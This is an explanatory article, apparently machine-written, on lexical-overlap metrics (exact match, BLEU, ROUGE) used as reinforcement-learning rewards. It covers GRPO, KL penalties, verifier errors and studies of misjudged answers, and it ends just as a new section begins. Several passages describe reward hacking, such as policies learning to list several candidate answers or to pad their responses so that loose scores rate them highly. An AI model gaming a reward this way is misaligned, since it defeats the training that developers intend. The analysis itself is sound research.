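# What lexical-overlap scoring teaches language models when it is used as a training signal

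## What do exact match, BLEU and ROUGE measure, and how does a score become a reward?

Lexical-overlap scores grade a text by the words it shares with a reference answer, which a person or another model has written for comparison. The best known are exact match, from question answering; BLEU, from machine translation; and ROUGE, from summarization. Researchers built them to measure systems. For example, to compare two translation programs, they can run both on the same thousand sentences, score each output against a human translation, and see which program has the higher average.

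Since the mid-2010s, these scores have also been used to train models through reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, receives a number for each (the reward), and shifts toward the responses with higher rewards. An overlap score is a number, so it can serve as the reward. Commercial services offer this as a built-in option. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the scoring functions in its fine-tuning service, lists BLEU, six versions of ROUGE and plain string comparison, though OpenAI is now retiring these graders. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* has almost the same list.

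### Exact match and token F1

The usual definitions for short answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after both are cleaned up, and 0 otherwise. The scoring code, in Naver's copy of the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, converts both strings to lower case and removes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. It also removes decimal points, so an answer of 3.5 matches a reference of 35.

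Cover exact match (CEM) is looser than exact match. It gives an answer 1 if the reference string appears anywhere in it and 0 otherwise. OpenAI offers the same check as "like", and a version that ignores case as "ilike". OpenAI's strict "eq" check doesn't clean up the text first, so "mary shelley" fails to match "Mary Shelley".

Partial credit comes from treating the answer and the reference as bags of words, with the order thrown away. Token precision is the share of the answer's words that the reference contains, and token recall is the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

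$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If a question has several references, the script keeps the highest score.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the reference is "Mary Shelley".

| Answer | EM | CEM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
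|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Percy Shelley | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Mary Shelley, Percy Shelley or Lord Byron | 0 | 1 | 2/7 | 1 | 0.44 |

The first answer is correct and gives the author's full name. The second names her husband, and the third lists three people without choosing one. EM rejects all three. F1 correctly ranks the full name highest, but it ranks the husband above the list because he shares her surname. CEM accepts only the list, and recall gives the list the same score as the correct answer.

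People do not score perfectly either. In *SQuAD*, one person's answers scored 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1 against other people's answers to the same questions. Most mismatches came from inessential words. For example, "movement of the monsoon trough" scored against "monsoon trough" gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. This may be tolerable when the scores are used to rank systems, since every system loses points in roughly the same way.

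### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2002). Human evaluation of translations was slow and expensive, and developers wanted a metric they could run after every change to a system.

BLEU starts from n-gram precision. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the precision is the share of the candidate translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Taken naively, this is easy to fool. Papineni's example is the candidate "the the the the the the the", scored against "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so the naive precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice, and the precision falls to 2/7. In symbols,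 with the sums running over the distinct n-grams $g$ of the candidate:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count in candidate}(g),\ \text{highest count in any one reference}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count in candidate}(g)}$$

Clipping limits the credit for repeated words but does little else. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* scores "the the the cat mat" against the same reference and gets a single-word precision of 4/5, though no reader would accept the string. Precision is lower for longer n-grams, because only one of the string's four word pairs and none of its three-word sequences occur in the reference.

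The full score takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

Here c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's. The penalty is needed because precision alone rewards very short translations. The one-word translation "the" has perfect single-word precision if the reference contains that word. Measuring recall would be the obvious remedy, but BLEU allows several references with different word choices, and a good translation uses only one of those choices. The penalty applies only to candidates that are too short, so one that is too long loses score only through its unmatched n-grams.

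A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, which is a serious problem when BLEU scores a single response. In an example from Google Cloud, the reference is "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." The candidate "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars" scores 0.27. The candidate "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars" is just as close in meaning but scores 0, because no run of four tokens matches. Papineni and colleagues avoided the problem by pooling the counts over a whole test set before computing the score. Training needs a score for each response, so *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with BLEU as a reward, had to apply smoothing, which keeps an unmatched n-gram length from making the whole score zero. The plain formula works worst for very short answers. "Mary Shelley" contains no four-gram,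 so even a perfect copy gets no usable score.

BLEU also gives every word equal weight. Dropping "a" lowers the score as much as writing "ESA" for "NASA", and leaving out "not" lowers it only a little, even though the sentence then means the opposite.

### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2004). The concern with a summary is whether it covers the important points, so ROUGE began from recall. ROUGE-N is the share of the references' n-grams that turn up in the candidate:

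$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the references that the candidate matches}}{\text{all n-grams of the references}}$$

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives a recall, and dividing by the length of the candidate gives a precision:

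$$R_{L} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{reference length}}, \qquad P_{L} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{candidate length}}, \qquad F_{L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R_{L}P_{L}}{R_{L}+\beta^2 P_{L}}$$

The weight β (not the β in the training formulas below) sets how much recall counts. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary F1 score, which many programs now report. In his own evaluations, Lin set β so high that only recall mattered.

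For the *Frankenstein* question, the answer "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" has a ROUGE-L recall of 1 against the reference "Mary Shelley", but its ROUGE-2 is 0 because the middle name splits the reference's only word pair. The list of three writers has a recall of 1 on both.

Recall does not penalize length. This did little harm in the summarization contests Lin worked with, because the organizers set a word limit for every system. Without a limit, each added sentence can only raise recall or leave it unchanged.

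### From a number to a change in the model

Neural networks are trained by computing gradients, which measure how a small change to each parameter would change the objective, and adjusting the parameters accordingly. Overlap scores do not provide gradients directly, because they can be computed only for a finished text and change in jumps when one word replaces another. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason for using reinforcement learning, which needs only the score's value. The paper's software library offers BLEU and ROUGE as ready-made rewards.

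The language model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses.

1. The policy receives a prompt x and samples a response y.
2. The scoring function compares y with the reference and returns a reward R.
3. The update makes y more probable if R beats some baseline b, and less probable if it falls short.

The third step follows the policy gradient:

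$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and J for the expected reward. The reference appears only in the second step. The policy receives a single number for the whole response, with no indication of which words contributed to it.

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard method, trains a second network to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, 64 in that project, and compares each with the others. The advantage of response i is

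$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the response receives that same advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability.

The choice of score now matters in a way that the first table only hints at. If the three *Frankenstein* answers formed a group, their advantages would be:

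| Answer | EM | F1 | Recall | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | 0 | +1.40 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Percy Shelley | 0 | −0.52 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Mary Shelley, Percy Shelley or Lord Byron | 0 | −0.88 | +0.71 | +1.41 |

Using F1 as the reward moves the policy toward the full name, while using CEM moves it away from the full name and toward the list. With EM, all three rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing. The formula then gives 0/0, but *AgentMath* (2025), on a mathematics model that uses tools, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the result 0. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), on training models to reason, filters out groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong.

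When scores are graded, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a difference too small to report in an evaluation into a full-sized update. Two responses with BLEU scores of 0.20 and 0.21 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two responses with scores of 0 and 1.

Developers can also combine scores, but the arithmetic needs checking. Microsoft gives an example reward that averages the output's BLEU score against a reference summary with a check that the same output exactly matches a label. A summary identical to the reference earns 0.5. The label alone also earns 0.5, plus a little more if it overlaps with the reference summary.

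### The KL penalty

Most set-ups add a restraint. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref, and subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty (*DeepSeekMath* used 0.04). The penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting into high-scoring gibberish by keeping it close to the starting model, which already writes fluent text.

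There is some evidence that the penalty works. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the penalty, the model easily reached high reward, but its text became less natural as measured by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a separate language model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly documented family of language models, reports experiments with a range of values for β. Weaker penalties let the model move further from its starting point, and its average score over all benchmarks usually dropped, with one exception.

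The penalty is optional, and both *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* leave it out so that the policy can explore more freely. Both train on mathematics, where the final answer is hard to fake. It is much less clear whether leaving the penalty out is safe with a loose overlap score. Even when the penalty is used, it measures only how far the policy has moved, so it penalizes movement toward better answers at the same rate as movement toward padding.

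### Verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* also gave a name to the variant that now dominates work on reasoning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An automatic check, the verifier, replaces any learned estimate of quality. The reward is a fixed amount α if the response passes and 0 if it fails:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The project set α to 10. *ReSyn* (2026), which generates training tasks together with their verifiers, uses 1.

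The check behind a "verifiable" reward is often a simple string comparison. For school mathematics problems, the *Tulu 3* verifier extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored answer, which is exact match with an extraction step in front. This works well because a number can be written in only a few ways. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Some runs reached 89.4%, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. The same comparison can also serve as a verifier for names, dates and explanations, which can be worded in many more ways.

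### The same references in supervised fine-tuning

A developer who has reference answers could skip the reward and train the model to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At each position the model receives the true preceding words and learns to give the next reference word a higher probability:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where y* is the reference. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out a mismatch: the model practises on perfect prefixes but must later continue its own. Reinforcement learning on a metric appealed to early researchers partly because it removes the mismatch.

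*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one formula, which multiplies each token's gradient by a coefficient. In SFT, the tokens come from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the policy generates the tokens and the coefficient depends on the reward. Chang and colleagues compared the two methods by training the same base models both ways on the same 5,000 examples. One version of each model learned to imitate the references, while the other only had its outputs scored against them.

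SFT and training on an overlap reward go wrong in different ways. SFT on "Mary Shelley" raises the probability of those words in that order but not of her full name, so it is stricter about wording than any overlap score. But SFT will not teach a model to list three candidate answers unless the references contain such lists. A reward can teach this if the policy happens to sample a list and the score favours it.

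### Direct rewards and reward models

An overlap score can also shape training indirectly, by supplying labels for a reward model. A reward model is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to predict how good a response is. The labels can come from people, or from a rule or metric. *DeepSeekMath* used a rule to mark answers right or wrong, trained a reward model on those marks, and then used the reward model's output as the reward in GRPO.

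With a direct reward, anyone can read the metric's rule and work out which strings will score well, as in the tables above. When the metric is used to label training data for a reward model instead, its mistakes become wrong labels. The reward model may average them out, or it may learn the pattern behind them and apply it to new prompts, and it adds mistakes of its own. The metric's influence is also harder to trace, because a typical reward model scores a response without a reference. According to Gehrmann, developers commonly use metrics to generate training data for reward models and pay little attention to which metrics they use.

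### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A false positive is a wrong response that receives the reward, and a false negative is a correct response that does not. EM produces a false negative on "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley". CEM produces a false positive on the list of three writers if a correct answer must give only one name.

False negatives matter when string matching supplies the reward. Under GRPO, a correct response that scores 0 gets a negative advantage if another response in its group is rewarded, and the update makes it less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore understates the problem for string matching when it describes false positives as the only failure left in RLVR because there is no learned reward model to exploit.

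With graded scores, whether training treats a response as right or wrong depends on the other responses in its group. "Percy Shelley" has an F1 of 0.50. If the other three answers in the group are all "Lord Byron", with an F1 of 0, its advantage is +1.73, and training reinforces it.

Reward hacking is a change in the policy that raises the reward without improving performance on the intended task. It begins when the policy produces a false positive, an output that the score wrongly rates highly, and training reinforces it. The same fault in the score can be harmless for years while people use the score only to compare systems.

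Microsoft and OpenAI suggest different ways to notice it. Microsoft advises watching for a gap between the rewards on training and held-out prompts. This will reveal a policy that has memorized its training set, but not a habit such as listing several names, because the same grader scores both sets and rewards the habit equally on each. OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, which costs more but does not depend on the faulty score.

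## How often do these scores misjudge an answer?

Take the reference answer "The drug is not safe for children" and two responses, one false and one correct.

| Response | Correct? | EM | Token F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe for children | No | 0 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Children should avoid this medicine | Yes | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The false response omits only "not" from the seven-word reference, so its ROUGE-L precision is 1 and its recall is 6/7. The correct response shares only one word with the reference. EM gives both responses 0. BLEU without smoothing also gives both 0, because neither shares four consecutive words with the reference. If GRPO compared only these two responses using ROUGE-L, the false one would get an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1.

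### Causes

Negation is one of several reasons these scores misjudge answers. Most of the examples below come from two studies of question answering, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-examines research that relied on ROUGE.

| Cause | Reference | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
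| Paraphrase | Relief | Elevation | Correct, but every overlap score is 0 |
| Notation | 1/3 | 12/36 | Correct, but the strings differ |
| Length | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | Correct, but ROUGE-L F1 is 0.15 |
| Tokenization | s block | s-block | Correct, but EM is 0 |
| Incomplete reference | Peking | Jicheng | Correct (both are old names for Beijing), but every overlap score is 0 |
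| One wrong detail | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | Wrong, but ROUGE-L F1 is 0.50 |

The SQuAD clean-up deletes the hyphen in "s-block" without leaving a space, so tokenization (splitting a text into words or smaller units) produces the single word "sblock".

Longer answers score lower because of how F1 is calculated. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, recall is 1 and precision is 1/n, so F1 is 2/(n+1). Researchers often count a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.3 or more as correct. By that rule, every answer of six words or more fails when the reference is a single word. *The Illusion of Progress* found this to be ROUGE's most common type of error.

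A better rule for comparing strings won't fix an incomplete reference, because the fault is in the data. If the only reference is "Peking", the answer "Jicheng" will still be marked wrong.

### Mathematics

Mathematical answers should be the easiest case, because there is usually one right value and the checker only has to recognize the different ways of writing it. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how well four widely used checkers do this by applying 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Some rules cannot change the meaning, such as adding a full stop at the end, so a checker that rejects the result is wrong and no manual check is needed. Other rules do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number.

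The audit collected 307,420 verdicts. The acceptance rates below cover only equivalent rewrites of the kinds each checker is claimed to handle. There were between 22,953 and 31,266 of these per checker.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest cause of failure (share of failures) |
|---|---|---|
| String clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
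| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

The last two rows show the same software library with different settings, and their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Adding a full stop or a line break often turned an accepted answer into a rejected one. These failures should be easy to fix, since they have little to do with mathematics.

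By contrast, the cascade failed on equivalent rewrites only when it crashed. It also accepted all 206 wrong answers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, but none when the reference was smaller. Its numeric test allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is 1 for a reference of 10,000. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

Xin's percentages are not error rates for ordinary use, because models produce stray line breaks less often than the test did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects measurements on real model responses. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers recognize only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they recognize only 35% to 58%, probably because the answers can be worded in more ways.

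The survey also cites an audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. This share depends partly on how many wrong answers the model gave, so it isn't the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers.

### Short factual answers

Kamalloo and colleagues collected the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a dataset of real Google searches. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers by hand, and a third person settled disagreements.

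Exact match (EM) underestimated every system, by 24 percentage points on average, but the error varied widely. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% by EM and 71.4% by human judgment when it received only the question. DPR, an older system that copies its answers from Wikipedia passages, scored 45.9% by EM and 58.8% by human judgment. When InstructGPT also received 64 example questions with answers, its EM score rose by 21 points to 33.9%, but its score by human judgment rose by only 4 points, to 75.8%. Most of the EM gain therefore came from answering in the expected style.

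The same study sorted the 493 correct answers that EM had rejected. About half (50.3%) gave the reference answer in different words. Another 20.6% answered questions with several valid answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. A further 15.0% were either more specific or less specific than the reference, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960". The rest came mostly from ambiguous questions and wrong references.

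Newer models have the same problem. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 1,288 answers from eight open models by hand. Each question came with a passage that contained the answer, which should limit the variation in wording. Even so, the correlation with human verdicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was only 0.22 for EM and 0.40 for F1, counting F1 scores of 0.5 or more as correct. Lowering that threshold to 0.3 raised the correlation only to 0.45, and raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced the correlation to 0.24. The best LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the answers, reached 0.85.

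The EM figure may make EM look less accurate than it is. One of the eight models had no exact matches in the hand-checked sample, although its EM score was 61% on one of the four full datasets. The sample may therefore contain too many answers that EM rejects. Ho and colleagues also discarded 39 of the 200 questions they drew because the reference answer was wrong.

Cover exact match (CEM) removes the penalty for long answers. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) tested it under the name "EM" on four models and four datasets. They measured its agreement with the majority verdict of three human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. CEM's kappa ranged from 0.28 to 0.61. The LLM judges in the same test mostly did better, often scoring above 0.8. CEM still rejects synonyms, such as "atomic bomb" when the reference is "nuclear weapon".

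Strict EM, by contrast, almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it can miss most of the right ones. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of what language models know, EM recognized 669 correct answers to questions about who is married to whom. An LLM judge accepted 2,887 more, and 129 of the 135 that the researchers checked by hand were correct. If that rate holds for the rest, EM found only about one correct answer in five.

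Human verdicts on short factual answers are probably reliable. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), three people graded answers to 1,200 trivia questions, and on average each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time. Kamalloo and colleagues had more ambiguous questions, and their two annotators disagreed on 13.6% of answers. That disagreement adds noise, but much too little to explain a gap of 59 points.

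List answers are also harder to score, because each item needs its own verdict. *ListQA* (2026) compared automatic and human verdicts on 3,313 list items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model. An LLM judge reached a kappa of 0.79 with the human verdicts and agreed with them more often than a ROUGE threshold did.

### Translation

An early criticism of BLEU concerns word order. In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn pointed out that a translation can often be rearranged in a huge number of ways without lowering its BLEU score. Google Cloud's example of a Mars rover shows how this works. The reference is "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." The candidate "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars." splits into six pieces at the points where two neighbouring words do not form a pair in the reference:

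A | NASA | rover is | fighting | a massive | storm on Mars.

BLEU only counts matching n-grams, and every match lies inside one of these pieces, so reordering them cannot lose a match. For example, "Fighting a massive NASA rover is a storm on Mars." scores at least as high as the original. There are 120 such orderings even with the last piece fixed.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) regularly tests metrics against human ratings. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) tested them against expert ratings of news, social media, e-commerce and chat translations. They concluded that neural metrics were better and more robust, and advised readers in the subtitle to "Stop Using BLEU".

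The 2025 results are less clear-cut. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics at two levels. The system-level test checked whether a metric agrees with human raters on which of two translation systems is better, and gave more weight to clear differences. The segment-level test checked whether the metric and the rater agree on which of two translations of the same passage is better, or agree that they are tied. The averages below cover 14 language pairs.

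| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BLEU on word pieces (spBLEU) | 0.784 | 0.551 |
| chrF, which matches runs of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22, a neural metric trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Sentinel-cand, which sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Each column can be read separately, but the two use different measures, so the size of the drop between them has no exact meaning. In an unweighted count, BLEU gives the higher score to the system that people prefer in about 77% of comparisons.

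For single passages, BLEU gets 0.543, while picking a winner at random would get roughly 0.40 if about 19% of pairs are ties. The 19% estimate comes from a test metric that uses only the source text. It gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it can be right only when the human ratings are tied, and it gets 0.193. BLEU is only 0.05 above a third metric, which uses neither the source nor the reference. No metric in the test did much better than BLEU; the highest result was 0.558.

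BLEU and spBLEU differ only in how they split the text, so comparing them also isolates the effect of tokenization. The effect is small, about 0.01 at either level.

Lavie and colleagues were surprised that string-based metrics beat COMET-22, which goes against the advice of Freitag and colleagues. They mention harder source texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages as possible reasons, without settling on one. Part of the system-level gap arose because developers had tuned some of the competing translation systems to score well on metrics such as COMET-22, which made COMET-22 less accurate at comparing systems. With those systems left out, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU barely moved, from 0.770 to 0.769.

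### Summaries and long answers

Chin-Yew Lin's original tests of ROUGE compared the average scores of summarization systems with average human ratings. These tests support using ROUGE to rank systems, but they don't show how well it judges a single summary. Single summaries are also harder for people to judge. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators marked the errors in summaries, and the F1 between their markings was 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the texts and the matching rule. No metric can agree closely with both groups when they disagree this much.

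The clearest evidence on ROUGE's accuracy for individual answers comes from research on hallucination detectors, which are meant to flag false answers. Many researchers tested these detectors by counting an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 was below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* repeated these tests with GPT-4o mini as the judge of correctness, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of questions. The prompts asked for brief answers, but the models often gave longer ones.

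The choice of labels changed the results substantially. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, the AUROC of a detector based on the model's own uncertainty fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. That is a drop of 31%. The paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score instead of the starting one.

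Answer length explains much of this misjudgment. A "detector" that measured only the length of the answer reached 0.934 on the same data with ROUGE labels, higher than any of the real detectors, but 0.634 with the judge's labels. Long answers do tend to be wrong somewhat more often, but ROUGE marks nearly all of them wrong. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether they were correct or not.

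Three people also graded 200 of the answers. ROUGE's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.14, against 0.72 for the LLM judge. These figures exaggerate ROUGE's usual error rate, because the researchers picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The accuracy figures for the full datasets are more informative, though they rely on the judge alone.

| Model, dataset and prompt | Accuracy by ROUGE | Accuracy by LLM judge |
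|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral, NQ-Open, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama, NQ-Open, five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama, SQuAD, five examples | 22.0% | 18.3% |

Showing Mistral five examples nearly tripled its accuracy as measured by ROUGE but slightly lowered it as measured by the judge. The examples had mainly led Mistral to keep its answers short. In the last row, accuracy is higher under ROUGE than under the judge, so ROUGE must have counted some answers as correct that the judge marked wrong.

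ROUGE did better when the researchers dropped the threshold and used the raw score. Without examples in the prompt, its AUROC against the judge's labels was 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, compared with 0.62 and 0.68 for BLEU. GRPO also uses raw scores, so this is mildly encouraging for ROUGE as a reward. However, these figures pool answers to different questions, while GRPO compares answers to the same question.

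When answers are long, overlap can be so low that the scores are hard to interpret. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) scored four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions, and BLEU was below 0.01 for every model. A model with 20 billion parameters scored lower than two with 7 and 8 billion, and the paper presents this as a challenge to the idea that larger models answer better. A simpler reading is that two good answers to an open question rarely share many four-word sequences. Low scores can still carry some information. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agrees fairly well with human preferences between chatbot answers.

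### Ranking systems and grading single answers

A comparison of systems averages over hundreds or thousands of answers, so many scoring errors don't change the ranking. If EM rejects a fifth of every system's correct answers, all the scores are too low but the order is right. Random errors also tend to cancel out. Suppose a metric picks the better of two systems' answers on only 55% of questions, and its mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions, the better system wins the majority of comparisons about 99.9% of the time.

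In practice the mistakes are not independent, because each system has a style that affects all of its answers. In the data from Kamalloo and colleagues, Kendall's tau between the EM and human rankings was only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Most of the disagreement involves the two versions of InstructGPT, which gave longer answers than the other systems. EM and human judgment agreed on the order of 36 of the 45 pairs among the other ten systems, but only three of the 21 pairs that included a version of InstructGPT.

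Agreement between these scores and human judgment can also depend on the questions. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) ranked five systems by string matching and by human judgment. The two rankings were identical on trivia questions, but all five systems changed places on questions from Google searches.

Training uses the score of each individual response. If a badly worded reference lowers every score in a GRPO group by the same amount, the comparison with the group's average cancels it out. Wording therefore affects training when it changes some responses' scores more than others. EM ordered 36 of 45 pairs correctly, but each comparison used averages over 301 questions, so this is little evidence that EM can reliably compare individual responses.

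Among these studies, WMT's segment-level test is the closest match to GRPO because it also compares different outputs for the same input. BLEU agreed with human raters on 54% of those pairs, ties included. GRPO's comparisons are probably harder because the responses in a group all come from one policy and tend to be more alike, whereas the WMT translations came from around 20 systems for each language pair. When two responses are closer in quality, a difference in wording can more easily outweigh the difference in quality.

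## When does a scoring error become a learned behaviour?

A scoring error changes a model only if training reinforces the responses that benefit from it. Random errors mostly slow learning down. But if a certain kind of response triggers an error that raises its score, the policy can learn to produce that kind of response habitually.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it rewards, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it refuses. If the errors are random, a correct response earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Writing r* for the true reward (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and r for the reward the verifier gives,

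$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

The first term is the same for every response, so subtracting the group's average during training removes it. This leaves the true reward multiplied by J, or Youden's index. A verifier that rewards 20% of wrong responses and fails to reward 10% of correct ones has a J of 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the policy then changes over time. In the simplest case, where w is the share of wrong responses and η is the learning rate,

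$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong responses die out.
- If J is zero, as with a coin flip, training has no direction.
- If J is negative, wrong responses take over.

The equation also implies that noise affects the speed of learning but not its final result. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If the policy never produces a correct response, w stays at 1 even with a perfect verifier.

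Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped some of the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
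| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

### Where experiments depart from the prediction

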